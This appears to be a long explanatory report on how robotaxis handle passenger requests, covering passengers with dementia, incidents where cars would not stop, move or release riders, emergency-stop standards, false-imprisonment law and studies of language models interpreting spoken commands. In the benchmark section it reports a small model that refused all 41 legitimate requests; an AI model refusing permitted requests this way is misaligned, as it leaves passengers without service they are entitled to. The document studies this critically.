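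Five people with mild cognitive impairment and their carers watched videos of the system and gave it average scores between 3.5 and 4.6 out of 5. The lowest scores were for how easy the app was to use and remember. Nobody rode in a car during the evaluation, and all the participants had taken part in earlier interviews, which may have made them score the system more generously.

The prototype's design covers illness, anxiety, sleep, detours and breakdowns or crashes, but not a passenger with dementia who asks to go to a house where she no longer lives. Riders can change the destination on the screen, so the car would probably take her there. The designers could extend the same approach to this case. While she can still make such decisions, the passenger might list five places where the car may take her without asking anyone, and name her daughter and a neighbour as the people to call if she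 asks to go anywhere else. She might add that if she wants to get out, the car should stop near a shop and play her a recorded message in her daughter's voice.

English law encourages this kind of planning without making it binding. In *Fluctuating Capacity in Context* (2021), barristers at 39 Essex Chambers ask what would help people whose capacity comes and goes plan for the times when they cannot decide. But the only advance decision that binds others under the 2005 Act is a refusal of medical treatment. A written statement about car journeys is evidence of her wishes, which anyone deciding in her best interests must consider. If she has capacity on the morning of the ride, she can ignore her own list. A company consulting the official Code of Practice should take care, because 39 Essex Chambers (2025) warn that case law has overtaken parts of it.

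Scholars disagree about how much authority the earlier plan should have. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a person's competent wishes should govern her later life with dementia, because they express her own idea of how her life should go. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied that this neglects the person who exists now, with her own pleasures and fears. Dworkin's view has some force when the stakes are high and the woman cannot understand them, but much less for a car ride. If she now hates the day centre, it would be wrong to take her there every morning just because she once chose it.

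The plan should therefore specify whom the car calls and where it waits, but it should not require her to complete the trip. It should also expire after perhaps six months unless she and her daughter review it. One participant in the 2022 study said that a person with dementia could deteriorate so much in that time that she "can't even push a button".

### What paratransit drivers do

American transit agencies have long carried people who might wander off. They run *paratransit*, a pre-booked service for disabled people who cannot use ordinary buses. Federal disability rules bar agencies from requiring a disabled rider to bring an attendant. Many therefore ask families in advance whether the rider can safely be left alone. If not, someone has to meet the vehicle.

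When nobody is there to meet her, the driver typically keeps her on board while a dispatcher phones her emergency contacts. The driver may then take her back to where she started or to another safe place, and the agency may call the police or social services if it can't reach anyone. Families who repeatedly fail to turn up may lose the service. Losing it is hard on the rider, who has done nothing wrong, but a driver who waits half an hour with her makes the other passengers late.

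A robotaxi company could copy much of this. The woman's booking could name a staff member at the day centre, who would confirm on a phone that she had arrived. If no one did, an agent would call the centre before the car left. If she became upset halfway, the day centre, where people know her, might be the best place to take her unless she still insisted on getting out.

The driver is harder to replace. After a few weeks, a paratransit driver knows that the woman talks about Mill Lane whenever it rains and that she settles down if he asks about her garden. He can also see her step towards the road. A remote agent first speaks to her when something has already gone wrong. It would help if a company that regularly carried such passengers routed their calls to the same few people.

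### Should the car guess?

Paratransit agencies learn about a rider's needs because she or her family tells them. A robotaxi could use its microphones and cameras to try to infer impairment from long pauses, repeated questions or a puzzled expression. This would reach people who have no diagnosis or are ashamed of one, and whose families have never made a plan.

Companies already infer when something is wrong with a passenger. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Riders Are Falling Asleep, Finding Trash, Giving Birth*, a Waymo in San Francisco detected "unusual activity" in December 2025, and the remote assistant who checked in found a woman giving birth. The prototype by Kondyli and colleagues monitors a rider's eyes and mouth for signs of drowsiness after calibrating itself to her face. Ten older adults recorded their faces for the validation study. These systems look for passengers who may need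 help but do not assess whether a passenger is competent to give instructions.

A system that judged competence would make many more mistakes. A man who pauses and searches for words may have had a stroke that left his judgement intact, or may be speaking his third language. Austin's experience with sleeping passengers is also discouraging, since nearly all of those alarms ended without a trip to hospital, and closed eyes are far easier to recognise than confusion about where one lives. Under the 2005 Act, nobody may establish that a person lacks capacity merely from their age or appearance, or from behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions about them. Software that scored voices for dementia and then ignored instructions from low scorers would come very close to breaking that rule.

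The car should respond to the request instead. If any passenger on a regular weekday trip asks for an address she has never used, the car can name both places, ask which she wants and offer to connect her to a person. This would take most passengers a few seconds. The woman might confidently answer "Mill Lane", so asking will not prevent every mistake, but the car would be treating her like everyone else and giving her a chance to notice this one. An agent could reasonably call her if she showed signs of distress, provided that those signs did not also reduce her control over the car.

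Her privacy matters even if the car never infers that she has dementia. A survey of 85 older adults for the prototype found they were uncomfortable with companies storing data longer than necessary and with outsiders viewing or selling it. The designers responded by having the rider's own phone place emergency calls, so the car never receives data on whose number it is. A robotaxi company could likewise store the instruction "call this contact if the destination changes" without storing the word "dementia".

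The daughter does not need to see every journey either. A live map would reassure her, but it would also show her mother's visit to the solicitor. An alert sent only when her mother asked for help, or when an agent was still worried after speaking to her mother, would protect the mother on the morning of the Mill Lane ride and keep her other trips private.

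## Passengers who need to stop, get out or drive away

A passenger who is clear about what she wants may still be unable to make the car do it. During one Waymo ride in 2024 the car would not stop, and during another it would not leave.

### The car that kept circling

In mid-December 2024, Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur, was riding through Scottsdale, Arizona, to catch a flight home to Los Angeles when his Waymo began circling a car park. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025), he told a support agent that he was getting dizzy and couldn't get out, and asked whether someone had hacked the car. The agent told him to open his app and said she would try to pull the car over, but she seemed to struggle to stop it. Fortune (2025) reported that she said the problem might be a "routing issue".

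Waymo said the delay lasted about five minutes, after which the car drove Johns to his destination. The Los Angeles Times first reported that he had missed his flight, then issued a correction saying he had nearly missed it.

Johns wanted the car to stop circling or, failing that, to let him out. Waymo's cars have a pull-over button, though it is unclear whether he pressed it. He had no way to stop the car once its route planning had failed, and apparently the agent didn't either. Stopping in a car park does almost no harm, so this should have been an easy request to grant. He said in ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025) that he had wondered whether he would need to jump into the driver's seat if the car reached its tenth loop. Waymo tells riders never to touch the driving controls, and climbing into the front of a moving car would have been more dangerous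 than the circling.

### The car that stayed put

On a Saturday morning in September 2024, a 28-year-old woman who gave her name as Amina V. was in the front passenger seat of a Waymo in San Francisco. After the car stopped at a red light at Mission and Ninth streets, a man stood in front of it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Viral video captures men trapping woman in Waymo* (2024). He left and returned with a second man, and they demanded her phone number while she asked them to move.

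She told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that this lasted a few minutes and that she was afraid more men would gather. The car's screen showed a message that help would come shortly. After the men had moved, the car stayed still until she pressed the support button. Staff asked if she was all right, and the car set off. They offered to call the police, but she declined.

Amina needed the car to drive away. A human driver might have reversed, steered around the men or at least sounded the horn. Waymo lets riders sound the horn only at the pickup point. Once the road was clear, a button to make the car continue would have been enough.

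Waymo called such situations "exceedingly rare" and said it gave about 100,000 rides a week at the time, but it did not say how many of those rides people had blocked. Another San Francisco passenger, Madelline, told the Anchorage Daily News (2024) that during a ride at around 2 a.m., two drivers ahead of her stopped to shout and throw things at each other. Her car waited for the road to clear, while a human driver might have turned off the road.

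Amina suggested that Waymo could keep its cars out of the Tenderloin and parts of the SoMa district, where more people are in the street. That would probably prevent some incidents, but people who live there would lose the service.

### Stranded on a ring road

More than 100 of the internet company Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at once in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of March 31, 2026. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger saw a message on the car's screen saying that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually opened the door and left.

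Other cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. A traffic officer said the doors could be opened but that some riders hesitated to get out and called the police instead (The Express Tribune, 2026). A man surnamed Lu said he spent nearly two hours in his car while large trucks sped past. He supplied a video in which his calls to the number on the screen repeatedly cut off, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

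These passengers could open the doors, but that was little use in the middle lane. They needed their cars to move a few hundred metres to somewhere safe, and no passenger control could have done that if the driving system had failed completely. Someone had to come and move the cars or stop the traffic.

### Four kinds of request

Philip Koopman discussed most of these problems two years before the Arizona ride, in *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022), an excerpt adapted from his book on autonomous vehicle safety. His examples fall into four groups, and in each there is a risk whether or not the car does what the passenger wants.

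| Request | Example from Koopman | Risk of agreeing | Risk of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The car is about to drive into floodwater | It stops in fast traffic | It carries the passenger into danger |
| Open the doors | The battery is on fire and smoke fills the cabin | The passenger steps in front of a lorry | The passenger cannot escape |
| Move off | Someone threatens the passenger at a traffic light | The car hits a person | The attacker gets in |
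| Leave the design domain | The only way out of a burning town is through heavy smoke | The software drives where it may not see properly | The passenger stays in the fire |

In an ordinary car, the driver makes all four decisions and takes responsibility for the results. If somebody tries to break in at a red light, the driver chooses whether to pull away and risk injuring them. A robotaxi may have no passenger fit to make that choice. Koopman considers requiring a qualified driver on every trip, but points out that this would exclude many of the people driverless cars could help most.

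Koopman also doubts that designers could list every good reason for getting out. A passenger may be claustrophobic, afraid of the person beside her, or have changed her mind at a red light. Others may want to block traffic or get out on a bridge with no pavement. He concludes that if a passenger asks to get out while the car is moving, the car should sometimes agree, but it should probably stop first.

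In his best-known example, an eight-year-old who doesn't want to go to school should probably not be able to leave a school vehicle in the middle of a highway. But a fourteen-year-old might be mature enough to demand an emergency stop before the car enters floodwater, or to get herself and a younger sibling out of a cabin full of smoke.

The contrast is persuasive, but the children differ in their situations as well as their ages. If the eight-year-old's car were on fire, he should be able to get out too, and a fourteen-year-old who wants to skip school shouldn't be able to step onto a highway. In both examples, the right decision depends mostly on the danger. Age matters more when the car's sensors can't confirm what the passenger reports. If a smoke detector in the cabin went off, the company could open the doors for a child of any age once the car had stopped. Without a detector, staff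 would have to decide whether to believe an eight-year-old who said he could smell burning.

Koopman is sceptical of the usual solution of letting remote staff judge each request. They are expensive, and a company may not be able to hire enough of them to answer urgent calls quickly. Many distress calls would come at once during a natural disaster or on New Year's Eve, when many callers might be drunk. He rejects the view that remote staff make passenger controls unnecessary, and compares calling them to waiting in a customer service phone queue.

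The Wuhan outage supports him. One passenger waited 30 minutes to reach a representative, according to TechRadar (2026), citing Wired. Johns reached an agent, but the agent struggled to stop the car. Staff are still the best people to reassure a passenger or work out what has gone wrong, but a passenger should be able to stop the car or open its door without reaching them first.

### How an emergency stop works

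Suppose a passenger in a robotaxi travelling at 30 miles an hour smells burning plastic and asks for an emergency stop. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, set out how the car should respond in *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019). The car should react at once, for example by slowing down or announcing that it is about to stop. It should then look for a place to stop that is immediately available and outside the lanes of moving traffic.

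If there is no such place, the car should come to a controlled stop in its own lane. It might switch on its hazard lights and wait until the company allows it to move again. It could also warn her that other vehicles may be passing. If it will be stopped for long, it needs a way to stay in place without its own power, since a fire could cut the power and let the car roll.

The pull-over buttons in today's robotaxis do less than this, because the companies do not promise that the car will stop in its lane if it takes too long to find a safe place. Zoox staff also confirm the request before the car acts on it. That is reasonable when a passenger wants a coffee, but if the passenger's seat is burning, the car should start slowing down while the agent is still speaking.

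The consortium wanted an emergency stop to be always available and reasonably accessible, but hard to use by mistake, because it can halt the car in live traffic. It suggested warning labels, careful placement or a control that needs two motions. These precautions conflict with accessibility, because a cover that a toddler can't lift may also be too hard for a passenger with arthritis to lift. The consortium told developers to consider such passengers. It left open whether a passenger should be able to cancel a stop once it had begun.

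### Getting the door open

Passengers cannot always get out safely when the car stops. Futurism's *Pump the Brakes* describes a group of women whose Waymo stopped on a busy road. The screen showed an instruction to exit while a voice repeatedly warned of approaching vehicles. When they asked the support agent to move the car, he said staff had no way to "just physically move the cars".

Waymo gave a different account. It said that the riders had pressed "pull over" and that the car had stopped beside a pavement on a road with a 30-mile-an-hour limit. It also said they could have left at any time by pulling the door handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it. International Business Times UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* reports that one rider, Navarro, claimed the car unlocked only after she threatened to go live on TikTok. InsideEVs'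 *'Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone 'Trapped' Inside a Waymo* reports that Waymo replied that its staff never unlocked the door remotely.

Both sides could be telling the truth about the door, because a frightened passenger who pulls a handle once and finds that nothing happens may well conclude that someone has locked her in.

A second pull may not always work either. Estado de Minas' *Passageira fica presa em táxi que dirige sozinho* (2026) describes a video by Grace, a San Francisco passenger who could not get out of her Waymo when it reached her destination. An agent asked whether she had pulled the handle twice, she said yes, and he unlocked the car remotely. The story is based on her own video, and she said Waymo had not explained the fault. A commenter on the video asked what would happen if the same fault occurred after a crash that cut the power or set the battery on fire.

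The emergency handle in a Zoox works without remote staff, but a passenger has to pull it while pushing out on the door beside it. That could be difficult for a small child or someone with the use of only one arm.

Robotaxi doors work differently from company to company, so what a passenger learns in one car may not help in another. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in a Phoenix suburb, told the Los Angeles Times that companies should standardise how rescuers immobilise cars, open doors and contact remote staff. Passengers need a standard door handle at least as much, because they can't train on each model in advance as firefighters can.

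British researchers have used virtual reality to test what people would do in such emergencies. For the Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services* (2025), 91 people, including ten children who came with their parents, each experienced three of six simulated emergencies. In one, a stranger tried to open the door at a red light. In another, the taxi caught fire and its doors would not open. Participants wanted clear information about what was happening and safe ways out, including emergency stop buttons and manual door releases.

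Women and non-binary participants felt particularly vulnerable without a driver, and the study recommends panic buttons and alternative exits in its findings on sex. A second exit matters when the danger is on the pavement, because a Zoox opens only its kerbside doors at roadside stops. The study is better evidence of what passengers want than of how well they would manage, because each scene lasted 10 to 15 seconds and participants did not have to find a real handle in real smoke.

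### What the standards require

The 2022 edition of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, added a requirement to allow "unconditional on demand and safe egress by authorized operator or occupant", according to the summary in Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022). The requirements that egress be "unconditional" and "safe" can conflict, because a door that opens whenever a passenger asks will sometimes open into traffic. Letting the software keep the door closed until it considers opening safe would make egress conditional. The most workable reading is that the passenger decides whether to leave and the car must make leaving as safe as it can, usually by stopping first. The word "authorized" may also give a company some basis for excluding young children.

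Koopman credits Fred Perkins of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, with raising the subject in discussions on UL 4600. The group's own *AV Bill of Rights* is stricter. It would require a "fool-proof" way for untrained occupants to stop the car quickly and get out at any time, and it suggests a big red stop button. AI researchers used almost the same phrase, "big red button", for the control they thought it irresponsible to show a toddler. The group worries more about a faulty car than a mistaken passenger, which is reasonable for adults but does little to settle who may ride alone.

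In 2020 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published a best practice for companies that run driverless fleets. It recommends an emergency stop function "and/or" a call function, according to ANSI (2020), the American standards institute. Edward Straub, the consortium's executive director, compared these controls to the stop and call buttons in a lift, where passengers know they aren't in control but can still stop it and ask for help. But a lift stops in its own shaft, where nothing will run into it. The "and/or" is also a serious weakness, because a company could follow the advice by providing only a call button, like the one Lu had in Wuhan.

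California does not list a stop button among the things a robotaxi company's safety plan must contain. Britain may go further, since the Department for Transport intends its study to inform decisions about how much emergency support operators will have to provide.

### Always stop, rarely go?

A simple rule would be for the car always to stop when a passenger asks, but rarely to go when asked. This would help a passenger who notices danger before the software detects it. Elliot Slade told ABC7 (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026) that in May 2026 his Waymo drove through the cones into roadworks on Highway 101 and then sped up. If he had asked it to stop, it should have stopped immediately, even if the software had not detected what alarmed him.

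In a live traffic lane, the rule should depend on why the passenger wants to stop. If she feels sick on a fast road, the car should stop at the next safe place, but if the cabin is on fire, it should stop in the lane. The passenger therefore needs two controls, or at least a quick way to tell the car which kind of stop she means.

The rule is also wrong when the car has already stopped in that lane. The passengers on the Wuhan ring road would have been safest if their cars had moved, as would the women in the Waymo if the road was as dangerous as they said. Asking a car to drive a short way to a safer stopping place is a request to go, but a working car should accept it almost as readily as a request to stop.

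*False alarms* do little harm at a quiet kerb but can be very dangerous in fast traffic. At Waymo's 500,000 rides a week, one accidental emergency stop in every 10,000 rides would mean 50 unnecessary stops a week, some of them in live lanes. Controls that require two separate motions would reduce the number. Letting passengers cancel a stop would also help, but if a passenger pressed the button because the man beside her was threatening her, he could cancel it too. An agent should speak to the passengers before the car drives on, and the passenger who pressed the button should be able to get out while they talk.

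*An attacker outside* the car is the hardest case for the rule. If Amina had pressed "pull over" and the car had obeyed, it would have parked beside the men harassing her. Waymo told riders in 2024 that a threatened passenger's car might stay still until the police arrived, and that it might speak to bystanders through an outside speaker. These measures may deter some people, but a stationary car keeps the passenger where the attacker can reach her.

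Jalopnik urges caution because passengers with command of the car could order it to do something illegal, and because emergency dispatchers cannot send police to a moving vehicle. The concern about dispatchers is not very convincing for a robotaxi, because the company knows the car's location and destination and could tell the police where to meet it.

The concern about illegal orders is stronger, but it applies mainly to a button that makes the car go even when that is illegal or unsafe. A safer button would make the car leave by any legal, clear route. The car could reverse, change lanes or turn down a side street, as a driver might have done for Madelline, but it would never drive into anyone. The button would not have freed Amina while men stood in front of her car and traffic waited behind, but it would have got her moving as soon as the men stepped aside.

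Someone might misuse such a button to leave the scene of a crash or avoid the police, so the company would need to be able to stop the car again. But the risk of a false request is small if the car still obeys traffic law and checks that the road is clear. The software would still do the driving, so Google's old argument against passenger controls, that people would override good decisions with bad ones, is weak here.

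A request to leave the operational design domain is much riskier, because the car's own checks may fail there. Heavy smoke could hide a stopped vehicle from both the car's sensors and the passenger. But the passenger may burn if the car doesn't enter the smoke, and she may be able to see that the fire is catching up. A licensed adult could in principle drive herself out in a Waymo with a steering wheel, but not in a Zoox, which has none.

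The company would do better to plan for this than to leave the decision to a frightened passenger. It could agree with the fire service which roads its cars may use in an evacuation and how slowly they should drive, then change the limits for every car in the area at once. If the plan fails or the network goes down, a passenger facing near-certain death should be able to tell the car to try to drive out. A rule of "rarely" allows this, but somebody must build the control before a fire happens.

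### When refusing becomes detention

A company that keeps a passenger in the car against her will may be breaking the law. In England and the United States, *false imprisonment* broadly means intentionally confining someone without consent or another legal justification. It is a civil wrong and can also be a crime. The confinement can be brief and need not involve force.

A moving vehicle can confine someone without a lock. In *Whittaker v. Sandford* (Maine, 1912), a yacht owner let a woman move about on board but refused her the small boat she needed to get ashore, and the court treated this as imprisonment. A passenger is in much the same position if she asks to get out and her robotaxi keeps driving past suitable places to stop.

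The company might rely instead on *Herd v Weardale Steel*, a 1915 House of Lords decision. A miner stopped work and asked to go up before his shift ended, and his employer made him wait although the lift was available. The judges held that this was not false imprisonment, because he had gone down the mine on agreed terms. A robotaxi company could say that its passenger likewise agreed to ride to her destination. But Waymo would have difficulty making that argument, because it tells riders that they can end the ride early at any time.

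A passenger who boards a car implicitly accepts that it cannot stop instantly. If she asks to stop and the car needs two minutes to leave a freeway and reach a quiet street, the company is carrying out her request. The company's position is much weaker if the car could safely stop but an agent decides to finish the trip anyway.

Intention also matters. Grace's door and Johns's circling car seem to have been faults, and staff tried to help in both cases. If a fault injures someone, negligence is a more natural claim. But if an agent knows that a passenger wants to leave, and the agent could safely release the door, keeping it shut is deliberate, and an unpaid cleaning fee would be a bad reason to do it.

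A passenger who knows of a reasonable way out is usually not legally confined. But a passenger has to pull a Waymo's door handle twice to get out, and if nobody has told her this, the company may find it hard to argue that she was free to go. A door that opens onto a ring road is also not a reasonable way out, so an unlocked door would be a weak defence for a company that could have moved the car and chose not to.

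Preventing serious harm can justify a short delay in letting a passenger out. On a highway, the company could defend keeping Koopman's eight-year-old inside until the car reached a safe place, and then until an adult came for him, since he is too young to look after himself at the roadside. It would struggle to defend keeping a fourteen-year-old inside when she wanted to get out on a familiar shopping street in the afternoon. Her mother may have told the company to bring her straight home, but a bus driver would let her off. The car should also let her out and notify her mother where she got out.

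## Spoken instructions and language models

A father taking a robotaxi to catch a train with his eight-year-old daughter says, "Go faster, I'm late." Unlike a press of the stop button, this sentence could mean several things. He may want the car to drive closer to the speed limit, overtake the bus in front or find a quicker route, or he may just be grumbling. If his daughter repeats the words a minute later, the car's software also has to determine whether to treat them as an instruction when a child says them.

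Older voice assistants respond to fixed phrases. Newer ones use a *large language model*, software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have added ChatGPT-based features to their cars' assistants. Passengers can now make requests in their own words, so engineers can no longer list every sentence that the car might act on.

### From a sentence to the driving

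A spoken request can pass through four steps. Software transcribes the speech, and a language model interprets the text as an action the car could take. A permission check then determines whether the car should take that action for this person at this moment. If so, the request goes to the planner, the part of the ADS that chooses the car's speed and path.

Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, built a simulated taxi that works roughly this way, except that the passenger has to confirm each request instead of the system checking who is speaking. A speech-recognition program transcribes the father's words, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, must then match them to one of three commands: drive faster, drive more carefully or stop. Its reply is "You want me to drive faster, is this correct?", and the car changes nothing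 until he agrees.

His answer selects one of two driving programs, a fast one and a comfortable one. Both learned by trial and error in a simulated town, gaining points for good driving and losing them for bad. At each step they can raise or lower the car's speed by up to 3 metres per second. The fast program earns up to 3 points for driving close to the speed limit. The comfortable one earns at most 1.5 and loses points for sudden changes in acceleration. Both lose 50 points for a collision and 10 for speeding, but no separate rule prevents them from speeding. After a stop command, they also lose 50 points each time they fail to brake while the car is moving.

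The car did not crash with either program in 25 simulated trips. It averaged 4.51 metres per second with the fast program and 4.40 with the comfortable one, a difference of about 2.5%, which would save the father half a minute on a 20-minute ride. There was little time to gain because the simulated road had a single lane in each direction and several places where the car had to stop. The father would be more likely to notice how closely the car followed the traffic ahead, since the gap averaged 3.0 seconds with the fast program and 6.4 seconds with the comfortable one.

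A passenger who asks to go faster and then feels the car brake may think it has ignored him. Braoui and colleagues therefore use the language model again to detect and explain conflicts between the request and the driving, for example by mentioning a traffic light ahead. This is considerate, but the explanation may be wrong. The language model receives the car's action and surroundings but not whatever led the driving program to brake, so it generates the most plausible safety reason based on what is nearby.

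The system interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly. It mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request for a more comfortable ride. The passenger could correct this when the system asked her to confirm, but the car would keep driving while she said no and tried again. Asking first makes sense for "go faster", because a few seconds' delay does no harm. When someone asks to stop, the car should start looking for a safe place while it asks, since the theory of obedience favours requests that can be granted with little drawback.

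Three commands also leave out much of what a passenger might say. The language model's instructions don't let it answer that none of them fits, so it would have to turn even "I'm cold" into a driving command. Only the passenger's "no" would stop the car from acting on it.

### When the wording changes the driving

A planner could instead use the passenger's sentence directly. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision and Language* with recorded drives. Annotators had written an instruction for each drive afterwards, based on what a taxi passenger might have said to produce it. The researchers gave each instruction to a planning model and measured how far its path strayed from the human driver's.

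The researchers set aside about 20 scenes with extreme errors. In the rest, the best-worded instructions reduced the average error by 5.1% compared with giving no instruction, but the worst-worded ones increased it by about 8%. Different wordings of the same intended action could produce noticeably different paths. Instructions of 9 to 12 words, which are longer than "Go faster, I'm late", helped most, and shorter ones did worse.

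Some instructions made the driving safer. In one scene, the planner would have driven through a crosswalk in use, but it stopped when told to pull up at the kerb just before it. A passenger who points out something the car has missed could therefore prevent a crash. But a frightened passenger is unlikely to choose her words well, and the transcription may get some of them wrong.

Reducing every request to a few commands avoids much of this problem. Once the system has matched the father's request to "drive faster", the car responds the same way whether he begged, joked or swore. He can't ask for anything more precise, but he is also less likely to change the car's path by accident.

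Greer and colleagues told the planner to override a passenger whose request was unsafe, but all their test instructions were reasonable. The experiment therefore did not test whether the planner would refuse a dangerous one.

### Seven answers to a request

A permission check that can only accept or refuse would treat an unclear request the same way as a dangerous one. In *From Intent to Action* (September 2026), Afroze, Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could choose among seven answers. They wrote 202 scenarios, each with a command, the state of the car, the available functions and the speaker's role (driver, passenger, child or unknown). Each also specifies whether the system has authenticated the speaker and whether the voice might be a recording.

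The table shows how often the highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, chose the same answer as the researchers.

| Answer | When it applies | Gemini's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | The request is safe, clear, authorised and possible | 40 of 41 |
| Refuse | It is unsafe or the speaker may not make it | 44 of 57 |
| Clarify | It is ambiguous or incomplete | 19 of 20 |
| Require confirmation | It may be fine, but affects safety, access or privacy | 19 of 20 |
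| Require manual control | The driver should do it directly | 16 of 20 |
| Emergency response | Someone may be ill or in danger | 16 of 16 |
| No tool call | The car lacks the function | 26 of 28 |

The right response to a request depends on the circumstances as well as the words. If a driver in a parked car asks for a temperature of 72 degrees, the assistant should simply set it. If a passenger in a parked car asks to unlock all the doors, the assistant should ask for confirmation.

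Overall agreement ranged from 40.1% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that can run on a modest computer, to 89.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini Flash scored 88.1% and GPT-4o 83.2%, and the differences among these three were not statistically significant.

The most worrying mistake is carrying out a command immediately when the right answer is something else. Of the 161 scenarios where this could happen, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made the mistake in three, and GPT-4o and Gemini Flash made it in two each. Llama 3.1 8B made it in 22, although its overall agreement was much higher than the smaller Llama's.

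A model that wrongly executes few commands may also refuse reasonable ones. When the researchers gave the smaller Llama only general advice about vehicle safety, it never wrongly executed a command, but it also refused all 41 requests that it should have carried out. A passenger who couldn't get the heating turned up would soon stop giving the car spoken instructions.

### Who is speaking, and who takes over?

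The researchers tell each model who is speaking, which a real car would have to work out. When the father and daughter both talk, the software has to match each voice to a person, and cameras already have trouble telling a tall teenager from a small adult. The benchmark realistically allows a speaker to be "unknown", but the tests don't measure what happens when the car confidently misidentifies a child as her father.

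The four roles also suit a family car better than a robotaxi. A robotaxi has no driver, and the list leaves out the account holder, who may be at home. If a mother books a ride for her daughter and the girl asks to go somewhere else, labelling her "child" doesn't establish whether her mother agreed to let her choose the destination.

Twenty scenarios call for manual control, such as one in which a driver at highway speed asks the assistant to turn off lane assist. The three best models agreed with the researchers on only 65% to 85% of these. Nobody in a robotaxi can take over, so the assistant would have to refuse or call remote staff, and the choice would matter a good deal to a passenger in trouble.

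The researchers also decided the right answers themselves, without independent reviewers, so the 89.1% measures agreement with one team's policy. Some of that policy could be wrong for a driverless car. Asking a passenger to confirm that she wants the doors unlocked is sensible if the car has stopped in a rough area at night, but the delay could harm her if she is afraid of the man beside her.

### Does the car do what the passenger asked?

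Choosing the right answer helps little if the car then does something else. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) tested models that produce the driving directly from camera images and a written instruction. It ran each scene at least twice with opposite instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight", both of which the car could safely follow.

The pairs matter because a car that always turns left appears to obey when told to turn left. For 93.2% of the successful runs in the main simulated tests, the system did not succeed when the instruction changed. LMDrive, the best of the six main systems, followed 12.2% of the instructions and never succeeded with both instructions in a pair. Another, Alpamayo 1.5, overtook a slow truck after being told to stay behind it.

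In scenes reconstructed from real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 completed all 60 runs without crashing or leaving the road, but it never followed both instructions in a pair, so a passenger would have had almost no say in what the car did.

Six further cases contain requests that the car should not carry out as worded. Two of the requests are to park in an occupied space. The other four are to overtake when that is unsafe, to follow less than a second behind another car, to cut in dangerously, and to drive at 14 metres per second (about 31 miles an hour) or more despite a speed restriction. The car should refuse in two of the six cases and do something safe instead in the other four.

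The six systems gave the required response in three of 36 runs, and all three were refusals. No system completed a safe substitute in any of the 24 runs that called for one. This would matter to the father because, if he asks for 50 miles an hour in a 30 zone, he still wants the car to take him to the station at 30.

A system could refuse a forbidden request and still drive unsafely. SimLingo, one of the six systems, never carried out the forbidden request but failed the safety check in all six cases. LMDrive passed the check in five cases. Alpamayo 1.5 carried out the forbidden request twice. Six cases are too few to estimate how often any of these systems would fail on the road. The researchers did not test similar but harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the cars refused too much. The systems produced no reply to the passenger, so the test covers only how the car moved.

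### Late for a meeting

*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, November 2026) describes a system that checks the request first and the driving afterwards. The system is built around Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, so it is fast. Jev interprets a command in about 0.13 seconds, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 seconds for the two GPT models tested.

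When a passenger speaks, Jev assesses whether they are explicitly asking the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law, and whether the command is unrelated to driving. It also assesses how aggressively they are asking the car to drive and which manoeuvre, if any, they are requesting. The system refuses a command if the probability that it is unsafe is 0.8 or more. If the probability is at least 0.2 but below 0.8, the system holds the command until the passenger clarifies it. It ignores a command that is probably unrelated to driving and accepts the rest.

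An accepted command then influences a decision that the system makes every half-second. For each available action, such as speeding up or moving left, a second model predicts where nearby vehicles will be over the next two seconds. Ordinary code works out whether the car would crash or nearly crash, and Jev picks the safe action that best suits the passenger. In one test, a passenger asked to move left while another car was approaching in that lane. The system waited 1.5 seconds before moving the car left.

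In simulated highway merges, the average speed was about 60 miles an hour with the request "I'm late for a meeting, please get me there quickly" and 43 without it. The same kind of request gained the father almost nothing in the simulated town that Braoui and colleagues used. A passenger therefore can't know what effect asking to go faster will have until the car tells him or starts driving.

The researchers tested the first check on 138 commands in English and Chinese, of which 23 were unsafe, 105 were safe and 10 were borderline. Jev and GPT-4o-mini both refused or held all 23 unsafe commands and blocked none of the safe ones. The newer GPT-6-luna also blocked all 23 but stopped about 4% of the safe commands.

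A perfect score on 23 commands is limited evidence that a system reliably blocks unsafe ones. A system that let through one unsafe command in ten would have about a 9% chance of blocking all 23. The set may also have been easy, since both GPT models got full marks. It includes requests to tailgate and to run a red light, but few passengers who want something dangerous will ask for it so plainly.

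"Go faster, I'm late" passes the first check because it doesn't explicitly tell the car to break the law. If the car is already at the speed limit, something later in the process has to keep it from going faster. The system's second check looks for crashes and near-crashes, not speeding. Neither check depends on who is speaking, so the daughter could get the car to speed up as easily as her father could.

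The predictions cut crashes from 26.0% of simulated merges to 2.4%. That is still about one crash in every 40 merges, each lasting ten seconds or less, which is far too many for a public road. The researchers did not test the system in a real vehicle.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The studies measured different things, so their results do not establish that Jev, with 23 out of 23, is safer than a model that wrongly executed two commands out of 161.

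| Study | What the system had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Braoui and colleagues | Match a request to one of three commands | 32 of 33 |
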